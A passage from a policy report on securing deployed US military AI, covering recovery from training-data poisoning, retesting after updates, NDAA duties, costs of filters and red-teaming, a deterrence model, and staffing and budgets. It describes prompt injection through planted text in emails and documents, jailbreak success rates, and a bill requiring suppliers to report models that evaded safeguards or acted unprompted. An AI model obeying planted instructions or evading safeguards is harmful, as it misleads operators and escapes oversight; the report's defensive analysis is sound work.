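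The latest version that seemed to work may not be safe to restore. Suppose the depot updates its model at the start of each month, an attacker poisons the training data in mid-March, and staff discover this in July. The versions from April to July are all suspect, so the depot has to go back to March's. It also has to clean the agent's memory and document store, because planted text there would mislead the old model too.

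A poisoned model may not have a single faulty line that a programmer can correct, as ordinary software does, because training spreads what the model learns across many weights. The reliable repair is to remove the bad examples and retrain from a version that was not trained on them. This requires the original data, enough computing power and time for new tests. If a supplier owns the model, the agency has to wait for the supplier to repair it. Until the model is repaired, the agency can remove its riskiest tools or give the work back to people.

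DOD tells organisations to define the conditions for retraining before a model enters service. They also have to decide when the model stops learning. A vehicle-recognition model that keeps learning in the field might adapt to new vehicles, but an enemy could then use decoys to mistrain it. Keeping the weights fixed during use and retraining on checked data is slower but much easier to defend.

### When an update needs new tests

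According to the Department of Defense, adding a model to an approved system typically does not require a new authorisation. The security team must still assess the model and scan for flaws, and the authorising official decides whether the risk has changed enough to require a new decision.

This default saves a lot of paperwork, but it is reasonable only if the assessment covers attacks on the model's behaviour. The triggers below go somewhat further than the guide.

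| Change | Minimum response |
|---|---|
| New weights, including after fine-tuning or compression | Repeat the security tests on behaviour and add recent attacks |
| New tool or privilege | Test the paths that lead to it and ask the official for a decision |
| New source of documents or data | Update the influence map and test with planted text |
| New instructions or filter settings | Repeat the prompt injection tests |
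| Software patch | Scan the system and check that the model still works |
| More sensitive data or a new mission | Recategorise the system and seek a new authorisation |

An urgent patch shouldn't wait for a month of trials while attackers exploit the flaw. Staff can install it, restrict the system's riskiest actions and finish the tests afterwards. This approach works only if the supplier can't change its model without notice.

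### Sections 1512 and 1513

Congress passes a defence authorisation act almost every year to set military policy. The act for fiscal year 2026 became law on 18 December 2025. U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) gave DOD 180 days to develop and implement a security policy for all its AI systems. The policy must cover prompt injection, model tampering, model extraction, jailbreaks and attacks through suppliers, as well as testing, monitoring and staff training. DOD also had to review its existing practices and report the gaps to Congress, including the risks from AI that staff use without permission.

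*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (U.S. Congress, 2025) requires DOD to write a physical and cyber security framework for the AI it acquires, covering weights, source code and training data. DOD must then change its purchasing rules so that contractors developing, deploying, storing or hosting that AI follow the framework. The strictest requirements, for the most capable systems, should protect them to a level similar to the government's own national security systems. Congress also told DOD to weigh the security benefits against the drawback of slowing AI development.

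| Duty | Deadline | Publicly known result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Security policy (section 1512) | 16 June 2026 | None found |
| Report on current practices (section 1512) | 31 August 2026 | None found |
| Progress update on the contractor framework (section 1513) | 16 June 2026 | None found |
| Contractor framework (section 1513) | None | None found |
| Standard assessment framework for models (section 1533) | 1 June 2027 | Not yet due |
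| Assessment of major AI systems (section 1533) | 1 January 2028 | Not yet due |

DOD may have met its deadlines even though no documents are public, because the report and the update go to congressional committees, which need not publish them. In July, the Washington Examiner opinion article *Binders won’t stop bullets* noted that the June deadline for the update had passed, but did not establish whether DOD had met it. The September software instruction covers part of the same ground, but it is not the department-wide policy that section 1512 requires.

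The framework for contractors may take years. Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, compares it with the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), DOD's scheme for checking how contractors protect sensitive information. CMMC began with the act for fiscal year 2020, and DOD finalised it only in autumn 2025.

Another gap in Section 1533 is that it requires assessments only of "major" systems, which have at least 500 users a year. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) point out in *The NDAA* that some of the most powerful systems may have only a few users. A targeting tool for a staff of 20 could be exempt from this assessment, though it would still need an authorisation to operate.

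### Changes since June 2026

*Trump Issues AI National Security Directive* (Edwards, 2026) lists the four pillars of President Trump's national security memorandum of 5 June as adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability. Assurance means that systems should be reliable, controllable and protected from unauthorised interference. But the memorandum also gave the department 120 days to revise its purchasing to bring in the newest models quickly. Basumallik and colleagues say it is unclear how that review fits with the slower assessment work under section 1533.

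On 13 July the Pentagon suspended the second phase of CMMC, which was to begin on 10 November, and started a review to reduce the burden on companies, according to the Washington Examiner's *The Pentagon is cutting red tape*. The second phase would have made outside assessments much more common, whereas the first relies mainly on contractors assessing themselves. The suspension does not cancel section 1513, but Congress wanted DOD to build the AI framework as an extension of existing schemes such as CMMC.

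A Senate bill from Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, would create separate duties for the largest suppliers, those with AI deals worth $100 million or more (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). They would have to tell DOD who can access their model weights and whether their models have evaded safeguards or acted without prompting. They would also have to report incidents such as stolen weights within 72 hours of discovery, report serious vulnerabilities within seven days, and certify at least every 90 days that their information is still accurate.

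The bill would help DOD learn about a supplier's problem before it affects the military. However, the 72-hour period starts only at discovery, and a skilled intruder may stay hidden for years. The threshold would also probably exclude a small company whose model runs on thousands of drones.

The 2027 defence act could set up a programme inside DOD to report, track and fix AI incidents and vulnerabilities. The programme appeared in a May draft from a House subcommittee, the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, along with a framework for authorising and deploying models rapidly. By mid-October the full House had passed its version of the act and the Senate's armed services committee had approved another, according to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (2026).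 As of 17 November, Congress still had to negotiate and pass a final text, according to The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026), so these provisions could change or disappear.

### The dispute over speed

Many of these changes stem from the AI strategy that the Department of War (2026) issued on 9 January to accelerate military adoption. Basumallik and colleagues quote its claim that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is how closely a model's behaviour matches what people want from it, so the claim is not directly about attackers, but the pressure to move fast also affects security testing. MeriTalk (2026) reported that in February military officials described a struggle to balance the mandate with safety and security.

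The argument for authorising AI systems quickly has some merit. An enemy that adopts a useful tool first may find targets sooner or break into more networks. Slow authorisation can also weaken security by keeping an old system in service or a defensive tool out of use. Staff who can't get an approved assistant may put sensitive documents into an unapproved one.

Critics reply that an insecure system may fail when the force needs it. Fielding a recogniser six months early, for example, is of little use if a cheap decoy defeats it. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Military Times that responsible AI "should be considered the same as operationally effective AI". In his view, testing helps the military ensure that a system works as intended and that its operators understand its limits.

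Both sides should want to know what causes a delay, because four weeks of red-team attacks might make a system safer, but four months of waiting for a signature would not. To reduce the waiting, the 2026 act requires time limits for officials who authorise cloud services, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). It also bars DOD from eliminating certain red teams without first certifying its case to Congress. Software that automates the paperwork could save more time. Time limits become dangerous if officials have to decide before the test results arrive.

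A rough calculation shows what the two sides would need to measure. Suppose a tool saves 1,000 staff hours a week and a security test delays it by 12 weeks, losing 12,000 hours. If a successful attack would waste 200,000 hours, the test saves time on average if it lowers the chance of such an attack by more than 6 percentage points. For a travel-form assistant, the possible loss is probably too small to justify the wait. For a targeting system, the loss might be lives, so hours are the wrong unit for both the delay and the attack.

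The case for the strategy would be stronger if DOD could show that missions suffered because tools were still awaiting approval, or that quickly authorised systems had serious incidents no more often than slowly authorised ones with similar privileges. Critics would have a stronger case if investigators traced incidents to skipped tests, or if red teams regularly defeated systems that DOD had rushed into service. Evidence that DOD had to withdraw such systems for repairs would also support the critics, because the repairs may take as long as the faster approval saved.

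DOD has published very little of this evidence. The House's proposed incident programme could supply some if it also records how many systems are in use and how closely people watch them. Otherwise a badly monitored system might look safe because nobody noticed the attacks.

The case for moving quickly is good for tools with few privileges and reversible mistakes, but much weaker for weapons and for agents that control networks. An enemy who finds a flaw in one of these systems has good reason to save it for a war, so years of trouble-free use in peacetime would be poor evidence that the system is secure.

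## Estimating what defending deployed models costs

A full estimate of the cost of defending a deployed model covers security tests and the engineers, computing, hardware and reserves needed for as long as the model runs. It also shows how each cost changes when the organisation adds another system. No defence ministry appears to have published such an estimate, so a defender has to build one from scattered prices and local figures.

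### How costs grow

An organisation pays some costs once, some for every system, and some for every connection between a system and something else. Most lines of the estimate include all three.

| Cost | Paid once | For each system | For each connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security engineers | Design shared controls | Configure and maintain the controls | Set and review access rules |
| Red teams | Build test tools | Attack the system | Test what planted text could do through it |
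| Data checks | List trusted sources | Check fine-tuning data | Check what the new source supplies |
| Monitoring staff | Set up a monitoring centre | Learn what is normal and investigate alarms | Watch for unusual transfers |
| Filters and logs | Develop or buy them | Run the filter and store the logs | Screen and record the extra traffic |
| Secure hardware | Build or adapt a site | Add protected servers or devices | Encrypt the link |
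| Retesting | Write common tests | Repeat them after each update | Repeat them when either end changes |
| Incident response | Write plans and train a team | Investigate and repair the system | Find out whether the attacker crossed it |
| Spare capacity | Arrange a second supplier | Reserve computing or staff | Keep a tested replacement |

Costs described as "paid once" can recur, since hardware wears out and plans go out of date. Filtering and logging costs also grow with use, so a busy chatbot may cost more to screen than ten quiet ones.

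The number of connections can grow much faster than the number of systems. If each of n systems connects to every other, there are n(n − 1)/2 connections. The table below uses invented costs of a one-time $5 million, $20,000 a year per system and $1,000 a year per connection.

| Systems | Paid once | All systems, per year | Connections between every pair, per year | Three connections per system, per year |
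|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $5 million | $200,000 | $45,000 | $30,000 |
| 100 | $5 million | $2 million | $4.95 million | $300,000 |
| 378 | $5 million | $7.6 million | $71.3 million | $1.1 million |

With 10 systems, defending the connections between them adds little to the cost. With 378, it costs more than nine times as much as defending the systems themselves if every pair is connected. Few organisations would connect every pair, but a platform on which any agent can call any other comes close. Limiting each system to a few shared services keeps the cost roughly in proportion to the number of systems.

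### Computing for filters and training

The best published measurements are for filters. In 2025 Anthropic introduced Constitutional Classifiers, separate models that check a language model's inputs and outputs for dangerous content, such as help with chemical weapons. The classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4% and raised computing costs by 23.7%, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company then reduced the computing cost.

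| Design | Extra computing | Serious flaws per million red-team queries |
|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters (2025) | 23.7% | 18.7 |
| One filter that checks the answer together with the question | About 36% | 8.8 |
| A small filter that passes suspicious exchanges to a larger one | About 7% | 8.8 |
| A probe that passes suspicious exchanges to a probe and a filter (January 2026) | About 1% | 5 |

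The two middle percentages are rough calculations from the relative costs that Cunningham and colleagues report. The flaw counts are small (the last row is based on a single flaw), so the later designs may not differ much in strength.

Most of the saving came from updating the large filter and the way it runs, which cut the extra computing from about 36% to about 12%. Putting a small filter in front of it brought the total to about 7%, because the small filter uses about a third as much computing as the large one and passes about 10% of exchanges on to it. A probe uses even less computing, because it is a simple calculation on numbers that the language model already produces while writing its answer.

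An agency may not be able to get protection for an extra 1%, because a probe needs access to the model's internal calculations. A customer who only sends queries to a supplier's model doesn't have that access and has to rely on the supplier's filter or pay for a separate one. In 2025, Anthropic estimated that screening Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku adds about 25% to computing costs. On a computing bill of $1 million a year, that would be about $250,000, compared with $10,000 for a probe.

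These percentages also leave out labour. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) estimates the overhead by counting the tokens that each filter processes and multiplying by the list price for a model of that size. An agency would also pay people to train the filter, test it and deal with its mistakes. The first version wrongly refused about 0.38% of harmless requests and the latest about 0.05%. On a portal with a million harmless requests a day, the first version would wrongly refuse about 3,800 and the latest about 500. If each refusal wastes two minutes, staff would lose about 127 hours a day with the first version and about 17 with the latest.

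Both versions were built to block requests for help with weapons, not to detect instructions planted in a supplier's email. A filter for prompt injection might cost about as much to run, but it might not work as well.

Adversarial training makes an image model more expensive to train, but no more expensive to run if its size doesn't change. If ordinary training costs $20,000, adversarial training at 11 times the computation costs about $220,000, and six retrainings a year would cost about $1.3 million. *Never compromise with vulnerabilities* (Jiang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a general trade-off between defences that need a lot of computation and lighter ones that stop fewer kinds of attack. There appears to be no public price for adversarially training a military image recogniser.

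### Testing, data checks and staff

*Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 proposal for outside assessment of leading AI companies, gives very uncertain estimates of what audits would cost. An audit lasting from several weeks to a few months might cost $300,000 to $600,000, and a longer, more thorough one $1 million or more. Continuous access with specialised technical checks could cost several million dollars a year. All of an AI company's customers could benefit from one audit.

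Military contracts are another rough guide to costs. DARPA's SABER contracts in 2026 were worth about $4 million to $5 million each. In January, the US Army awarded a contract for a prototype called GUARD. The notice on HigherGov, a site that tracks government contracts, puts its value at $6.3 million if the Army exercises every milestone. CDO Magazine's *US Army Awards Contract to Develop AI Risk-Detection Software for Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes GUARD as software for detecting and analysing unpredictable behaviour in AI systems. These contracts pay for research and new tools. The price of a routine red-team test on one deployed military model does not seem to be public.

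A defender can estimate the cost of finding a flaw from the hours testers spend. Anthropic's testers spent more than 1,700 hours attacking the newest filter and found one serious flaw, which would cost more than $255,000 at a hypothetical rate of $150 an hour. With the 2025 design, testers took an average of 27 hours to find each of the four worst flaws. Flaws become more expensive to find as a defence improves, so a budget based on the first year's discoveries will probably be too small.

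The cost of data checks depends mostly on how much data a person has to read. Two people who each label the same 10,000 pictures, at 30 seconds a picture, need about 167 hours between them. Thiergart and colleagues' draft standard for the highest security level would require all outside data to be held in isolation until it has passed automated screening and human review. A person who spent ten seconds on each of 155 million documents, roughly the size of the largest training set in the poisoning experiments, would need about 240 working years. Human review on that scale is practical only if software first narrows down the documents.

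Monitoring has a high minimum cost because staffing one post day and night takes 8,760 hours a year, or nearly five people working 1,800 hours each. For a system that keeps only text logs, the analysts will cost far more than the storage.

Incident response is harder to budget because most of the cost depends on which incidents occur. If the depot has to switch off its agent for four weeks and ten clerks take over the orders, they will work about 1,600 hours, not counting the investigation and repair. There are no good public figures for the cost of recovering from an attack on a military model.

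### Secure data centres and spare capacity

Amazon plans to spend up to $50 billion on nearly 1.3 gigawatts of AI and supercomputing capacity for the US government, with construction starting in 2026. That is about $38 billion per gigawatt. An ordinary one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $35 billion to $60 billion to build and about $1 billion a year to run, according to *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (July 2026).

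The government price is inside the ordinary range, but security could still add billions of dollars to it. Amazon's plan covers unclassified work as well as secret and top-secret regions, and it doesn't price security separately. If security added 10%, or about $5 billion, a comparison with a range $25 billion wide wouldn't reveal it.

In a smaller example, Australia announced a top-secret cloud for its defence and intelligence agencies in July 2024, at a cost of A$2 billion over ten years, according to SiliconANGLE's *AWS to build $1.3B top-secret cloud for Australia's government* (2024). The average of A$200 million a year also combines security with other costs.

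There is no public price for protection against the most capable states, but Thiergart and colleagues call for shielded equipment, five levels of staff vetting and two encryption devices from different suppliers on links between sites. If each link has its own pair of devices at each end, it needs four. Connecting five sites directly to one another takes 10 links and 40 devices, while connecting four of them only to the fifth, as a central site, takes 4 links and 16 devices.

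RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) concludes that organisations can already build highly secure data centres for running trained models. These sites would have limited connections, fixed software and restricted physical access, so repairs and model updates would probably take more staff time than usual. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* expects that closing the gaps in weight security would take substantial investment in hardware, software, staff and buildings. Neither report gives a cost figure.

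Timing also affects the cost. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the US policy institute IAPS, argues that building security in from the start is simpler and cheaper than adding it later. But security work is expensive if it delays the opening. The Carnegie Endowment estimated in June 2026 that a one-year delay would cost an illustrative 100-megawatt US data centre more than $500 million over its life, or about $42 million a month if the loss rose evenly with time. This is only a rough guide for government sites, because a commercial operator loses revenue during a delay, whereas a military one mostly loses the use of the computers.

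An organisation also needs spare capacity in case it has to withdraw a model. If two models share the work equally, each must be able to handle double its normal load. With three models, each must be able to handle 50% more than normal, and with five, 25% more. Using more suppliers therefore reduces the spare capacity needed but adds models to test. A replacement also has to work with the same tools and prompts, so engineers need to test that before an emergency.

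The American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) points out that data centres lack a federal designation as critical infrastructure, so no US agency is responsible for leading the response to an attack on them. A defence force can't assume someone else will have a replacement site ready. There appears to be no published price for keeping a military model in reserve.

### Retesting 378 systems

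Retesting is where a shared approach can save the most staff time. Suppose DOD's 378 AI use cases are each one system, and each system's model gets six updates a year. If a full security test takes 40 hours, testing every system after every update takes

378 × 6 × 40 = 90,720 hours

That is about 50 person-years at 1,800 hours each. The hours and the number of updates are invented, but the same calculation works with real figures.

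Now suppose the 378 systems use only 10 models. A central team spends 400 hours testing each model after an update, and each system then gets an 8-hour local test.

(10 × 6 × 400) + (378 × 6 × 8) = 24,000 + 18,144 = 42,144 hours

The total falls to about 23 person-years and grows more slowly as systems are added. If the number of systems doubles and they still use the same 10 models, full testing doubles to 181,440 hours, while the shared approach rises by 43% to 60,288. The saving depends on having many systems per model. With these figures, the shared approach takes fewer hours than full testing only if the 10 models serve more than 125 systems.

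The central team can measure how often a model follows planted instructions in a standard set of emails and web pages. It can't easily find faults that depend on one system's tools, documents or permissions. For example:

- The model may resist planted text in a clean email but follow it in the depot's badly scanned fault reports.
- A harmless mistake in the central test may become a false order when the model has the depot's ordering tool.
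- The update may interact badly with the depot's own instructions and undo a protection that worked before.
- Text may pass from the depot's agent to a transport agent that the central team never connected.

Eight hours may be enough to test the most dangerous paths on a simple system, but not on an agent with many connections. A better plan is to spend the full 40 hours on each of the 50 systems whose failure would do the most harm and 8 hours on each of the rest. Including the central tests, this takes 51,744 hours, or about 29 person-years. That is five or six person-years more than the plan requiring the least work, but more than 20 fewer than full testing everywhere.

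### A model of how much defence is enough

Testing helps only if the defender repairs the weaknesses it finds. Meanwhile, attackers keep searching for weaknesses too. In their October 2026 paper, *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, Majumdar and Chavan calculate when finding and repairing weaknesses is enough.

They start with a fixed list of N possible attacks. In each round of testing, the defender has at least a probability ε of finding any given attack that still works. Every repair is effective by the next round, and no later update undoes it. The chance that at least one attack still works after t rounds is then at most

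N(1 − ε)^t

With 1,000 attacks and ε at 5%, bringing this limit below 1% takes 225 rounds, or more than four years at one round a week.

Defenders need far fewer tests when repairs are broad, such as removing a dangerous tool, than when they are narrow, such as blocking one sentence. Suppose each test tries one of the 1,000 attacks at random. If each repair stops only the attack that the tester found, the defender needs about 7,500 tests on average to stop them all. If each repair stops a family of ten similar attacks, the average falls to about 520.

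The result changes when the attack surface keeps growing, for instance because new versions of a model accept longer inputs or call more tools. The defender can still fix each weakness eventually, but may never have all of them fixed at once. A team that fixes ten weaknesses a month while updates add ten new ones will always have some left.

Majumdar and Chavan then ask when an attacker would give up. In a Stackelberg game, one side commits to a plan and the other sees it before choosing a response. Here the defender moves first, and the model has these variables:

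- a is the effort that the attacker puts into searching for a weakness.
- r is how fast each unit of effort finds one.
- c is the cost of each unit of effort.
- v is the attacker's gain for each day of access.
- m is how fast the defender finds and removes weaknesses before an attack.
- μ is how fast the defender repairs the system after a break-in.
- L is the defender's loss for each day of access.

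The attacker finds the weakness before the defender removes it with probability ra/(ra + m), and then keeps access for an average of 1/μ days. The attacker's expected profit is therefore

(v/μ) × ra/(ra + m) − ca

For a very small effort, each unit brings in about vr/(mμ) and costs c. Further effort brings in less and less, so the attacker has no reason to start if

mμ ≥ vr/c

This is the model's condition for deterrence. In the paper's example, v is 4 and r, c, m and μ are all 1. The left side is then 1 and the right side is 4, so the attacker tries to break in and has a 50% chance of succeeding. If the defender doubles m alone, that chance falls to about 29%. Doubling μ as well raises the left side to 4, and the attacker doesn't try.

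Deterrence can cost more than the break-ins it prevents. In one of the paper's simulations, attacks are very cheap (c = 0.125) and the best plan spends all the extra money on faster repair. Compared with a plan that can only improve discovery, this plan reduces the expected time the attacker controls the system from 0.79 to 0.30 units and the defender's total cost from 6.57 to 4.10. A defender who expects many cheap attacks should budget for recovery as well as prevention.

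The game covers a single opportunity for attack. New deployments create more opportunities, so the chance of at least one break-in can rise even if the defender protects each system as well as before.

Some of the model's assumptions matter a great deal for military systems. The model measures harm by how long the attacker has access, which suits an intruder quietly reading messages but not the theft of weights, because a faster repair won't bring them back. It also assumes the attacker weighs gain against cost. A state that badly wants a war plan may have such a high v that no affordable defence would deter it. Attackers often can't see how well a military system is defended, so they may attack one that isn't worth the effort.

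The assumption that repairs work and last is also doubtful, since nobody has a complete repair for prompt injection and a new model version can bring old weaknesses back. Majumdar and Chavan suggest keeping a growing collection of past attacks and harmless inputs, and testing every update on both. The harmless inputs prevent a filter from passing by blocking everything. As the collection grows, retesting takes longer each year, so the 40 hours in the example above would increase.

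The paper's numbers are illustrative and don't come from real attacks, so a defender can't use them to set a budget. The condition is more useful for comparing changes. If cheaper tools halve the attacker's cost, for example, the defender has to double mμ to keep the same deterrence.

### Whether AI helps defenders more than attackers

AI tools can change both sides of that condition. They help the defender on balance if they increase mμ by a larger factor than they increase r/c, the attacker's rate of discovery per dollar.

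Defenders have some advantages over attackers: they have the source code, can test a system legally and openly, and can protect every user of a shared component with one repair. In the final of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025, automated systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in open-source software and repaired 43 of them, at an average cost of about $152 per task. The hours saved by the 101st Airborne Division's cyber agent also suggest that automation helps defenders, though the figure comes from the official whose team built the agent. Defenders can also run attacking models against their own systems. At $168, a run like those on AISI's hardened test network would be a very cheap red-team exercise.

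AI can also speed up defenders' paperwork. *A SoK for SoCs* (September 2026) tested three models on turning incident reports into information that other defenders could use. At list prices, running all four experiments cost about $75 with GLM 5.2, $84 with GPT-5.5 and $207 with Claude Opus 4.8. Because GLM 5.2 is open-weight, an organisation can use it without sending confidential reports to a supplier. That matters because 13 of 18 practitioners surveyed named data privacy as an obstacle to using AI, compared with 6 who named cost.

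About half of the warning signs that GLM 5.2 extracted were wrong. If it extracts 1,000 and an analyst takes five minutes to check each one, the checking takes about 83 hours, about half of that on false leads. The analyst's time would cost far more than the computing.

Attackers have less to check than defenders because they can try an uncertain result on the target and discard it if it fails, while a defender who installs a bad fix may break a system that people depend on. Midnight Blizzard, for example, didn't need anyone's approval to keep rewriting its malware with Claude. Computing is also cheap for attackers, especially with open-weight models.

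How much a defender gains from finding flaws faster therefore depends on how long repairs take. Suppose a defender needs 10 days to find a flaw and 30 days to write, test and approve the repair. If AI cuts the search to one day, the total falls from 40 days to 31, or by less than a quarter. An attacker who also needed 10 days to find the flaw, and can use it immediately, now needs only one. To cut the total time by the same proportion, the defender would have to shorten the repair as well.

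AI probably helps defenders more when they control the code, have good automated tests and can install fixes quickly, as the operator of a central cloud service often can. Attackers probably gain more against older military systems that need lengthy trials after every change, and against language models, where finding another successful prompt injection doesn't provide a fix. The existing evidence compares different tasks, so it doesn't show which side gains more overall. A useful test would give both sides the same AI tools and the same newly deployed system, then compare the cost of a working attack with the cost of a tested fix that still works after the next update.

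## Matching defence work to available staff and budgets

A defender who has estimated how many hours a system needs must then find staff to work them. Governments publish little about how many people defend their AI, and most available figures cover offices that also do other work.

### Staff

DOD's Responsible AI Division helps the rest of the department build AI that is lawful, reliable and properly tested. It had authority to hire 10 people in 2023, according to KJZZ, but had filled only three posts by February 2026. Officials told GAO they were unlikely to fill the others while their parent office was restructuring, Military Times reported. In April, 29 of the 64 tasks in DOD's plan for responsible AI were still unfinished. A council that lets DOD's organisations share solutions did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025 because the division prioritised other work.

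These figures are only indirect evidence about security. The division also covers ethics and law, and GAO explains that individual DOD organisations do most of the work on their own systems. The division's staff of three therefore doesn't show how many people defend DOD's AI. But the division's work includes testing and monitoring, and three of the 10 officials GAO surveyed did not know their projects' monitoring plans. Officials also told GAO that better access to expert staff would help them. DOD agreed to address the shortage but had not done so by 22 October.

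A count of AI security staff would be more useful, but DOD has not finished identifying its AI workforce as a whole. In 2024, DOD planned to assign codes to AI jobs by September 2026 and told GAO that it needed more money to finish. A year later, it had provided no further information.

DOD's operational test office oversees tests of whether weapons work in realistic conditions, so its capacity matters for AI that an enemy will try to deceive. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink from 94 people to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). He called some of its functions redundant. The order also ended contractor support, aiming to save $300 million, according to the Stimson Center's *Gutting Military Testing Office May Be the Deadliest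 Move Yet*. The office has since regained some posts, as GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) shows.

| Authorised civilian posts | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole test office | 89 | 30 | 45 |
| Cyber Assessment Program (part of the total) | 10 | 5 | 9 |

The cyber programme has recovered almost completely, but the office as a whole has about half its former posts. The office also cut the list of weapon programmes it oversees from 265 in 2024 to 173 in 2025, partly for reasons other than the staff cuts. It now oversees almost four programmes per civilian post, compared with three before the cuts, and would oversee almost six if it had kept the old list.

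Staff who assess individual weapons told GAO that they had been given more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both. They said this made weapons more likely to reach troops with undocumented faults. An assessor who knows ships well could easily miss a weakness in a drone's image model. The figures do not include the military's red teams.

Congress wrote NSA's AI Security Center into law in the 2025 defence act, and the centre's duties include guidance on countering attacks on AI, according to AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 6504*, an entry in a database of AI laws. NSA now calls it the Super Intelligence Security Center and describes its tasks but not its staff or budget.

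NSA as a whole has shrunk. The Record reported a plan to cut 8% of its civilian workforce, or 1,500 to 2,000 posts, and NSA had cut 2,000 people by December 2025, according to Nextgov/FCW's *NSA has met 2,000-person workforce reduction goal, people familiar say* (2025). Nobody outside NSA can tell how the cuts affected the centre, which might even have grown. The centre may soon have more work, because a bipartisan bill would require NSA to write guidance on protecting AI from foreign threats, according to FedScoop's *Lawmakers seek NSA playbook on AI security under bipartisan bill*.

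CISA, which helps civilian agencies, had lost about a third of its workforce since the start of 2025 and had not replaced its chief AI officer, according to Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026). The administration's 2027 budget proposed cutting up to 766 more jobs, about a quarter of the remaining staff, but CISA's acting director told employees that the agency planned to hire more than 300 people. These figures imply that CISA had about 3,100 staff left and had lost roughly 1,500, so 300 recruits would replace about a fifth of those lost. Some experts had doubted CISA's effectiveness even before the cuts, so restoring the old headcount might not be enough.

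NIST, the standards agency writing the AI overlays, has also shrunk. CyberScoop (2026) reported that NIST's information technology laboratory has lost about 89 people and now has 289.

Britain announced £8.2 million in initial funding for its Laboratory for AI Security Research from the government's Integrated Security Fund (LASR, 2024). Plexal's *LASR work commences* reports that the laboratory was also seeking private money or other support. At an assumed cost of £150,000 a year per researcher, the £8.2 million would pay for about 55 researcher-years. That could support useful research on how attacks work, but it is not a budget for defending the British forces' own systems.

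### Budgets

The Department of War has requested $58.5 billion for fiscal 2027 for AI and the command systems that connect its forces, according to its *FY2027 Budget Request Overview Book* (2026).

| Purpose | Request |
|---|---|
| "AI Arsenal", mainly government-owned computing infrastructure | $46.0 billion |
| Putting AI into equipment, systems and daily work | $6.8 billion |
| Maven and a network for coordinating strikes | $2.3 billion |
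| Research and development | $2.2 billion |
| Remainder, not itemised in the summary | $1.2 billion |

The summary has no separate amount for securing AI. Some of that spending must be inside these figures, since DOD plans to put the Arsenal in "secure, hardened data centers". More may be in the $20.5 billion request for cyberspace, up from about $15.1 billion in 2026, but MeriTalk reported that this request combines cybersecurity with cyber operations and research. DOD's more detailed budget documents may identify individual security projects, but the summary doesn't give enough detail to calculate a total.

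Without a total for AI security spending, nobody can judge whether it is keeping up with spending on AI. Security would receive $585 million at 1% of the AI request and $5.85 billion at 10%, and the published summary is consistent with either. A total alone could also mislead, because DOD might spend $500 million on fences, guards and encrypted links and have nobody to test whether its agents follow instructions planted in the text they read. A better budget would show security staff, testing and monitoring separately for each large AI programme, along with the number of systems they cover.

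The $46 billion request for the Arsenal depends on a separate budget bill, without which it falls to $12.5 billion. Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request to build U.S. Military's own AI infrastructure* describes one infrastructure line that relies entirely on that bill. A large temporary sum suits buildings and computers better than monitoring staff, who need to be paid every year, so DOD could end up with data centres that it can't afford to monitor.

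Congress also creates duties without funding them. The 2026 defence act set up a steering committee on AI and required it to report by 31 January 2027, but gave it no dedicated staff or budget, according to the Institute for Law & AI.

### What suppliers and operators should pay for

A short-staffed agency can make its suppliers do more of the defence work. Military Times reported that Emil Michael, DOD's chief technology officer, said AI companies have a responsibility to be "careful and thoughtful" about the "weaponization potential" of their models. He was talking about models that could serve as cyber weapons, not about who should defend the systems DOD runs. A supplier's responsibility for its model includes some, but not all, of the work of defending those systems.

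| Work | What the supplier can do | What only the operator can do |
|---|---|---|
| Training data and weights | Check the original data and protect its own copies | Check its fine-tuning data and protect the copies it holds |
| Prompt injection | Train the model to resist it | Limit the tools, and test with its own documents |
| Monitoring | Look for attacks across many customers | Recognise an order or target that makes no sense for the mission |
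| Updates | Repair the model and explain what changed | Test the new version in its own system |
| Incidents | Investigate the model and its own network | Decide what to switch off and how to continue the work |

Moving a model onto a classified network leaves more work for the operator. The supplier usually can't monitor an isolated system from its own offices, so the operator has to do it or pay for cleared supplier staff to do it on site.

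The staff time a contract requires can rise even when its price doesn't. Suppose a depot's supplier updates its AI model six times a year, and the depot spends 40 hours testing each update, or 240 hours a year. If the supplier switches to monthly updates, the depot needs 480 hours for the same contract price. The contract could limit routine updates to six a year, or make the supplier pay for extra testing when an update corrects the supplier's own mistake.

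Incidents cause similar arguments. If a supplier's email tricks the agent into ordering 5,000 brake pads, the model's developer may blame the depot for giving the agent an ordering tool, and the depot may blame the developer because the model followed the email's instructions. The contract should specify in advance who preserves the logs, who investigates and who pays while the agent is switched off. The Banks-Gillibrand bill would require the largest suppliers to report some incidents, but that requirement wouldn't determine who pays for repairs.

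DOD could learn which terms work by comparing its contracts. But officials at DOD and three other agencies told GAO that they were not prepared to collect lessons from buying AI, because their policies did not require it. GAO warned that agencies were missing chances to share good contract terms on data rights and testing.

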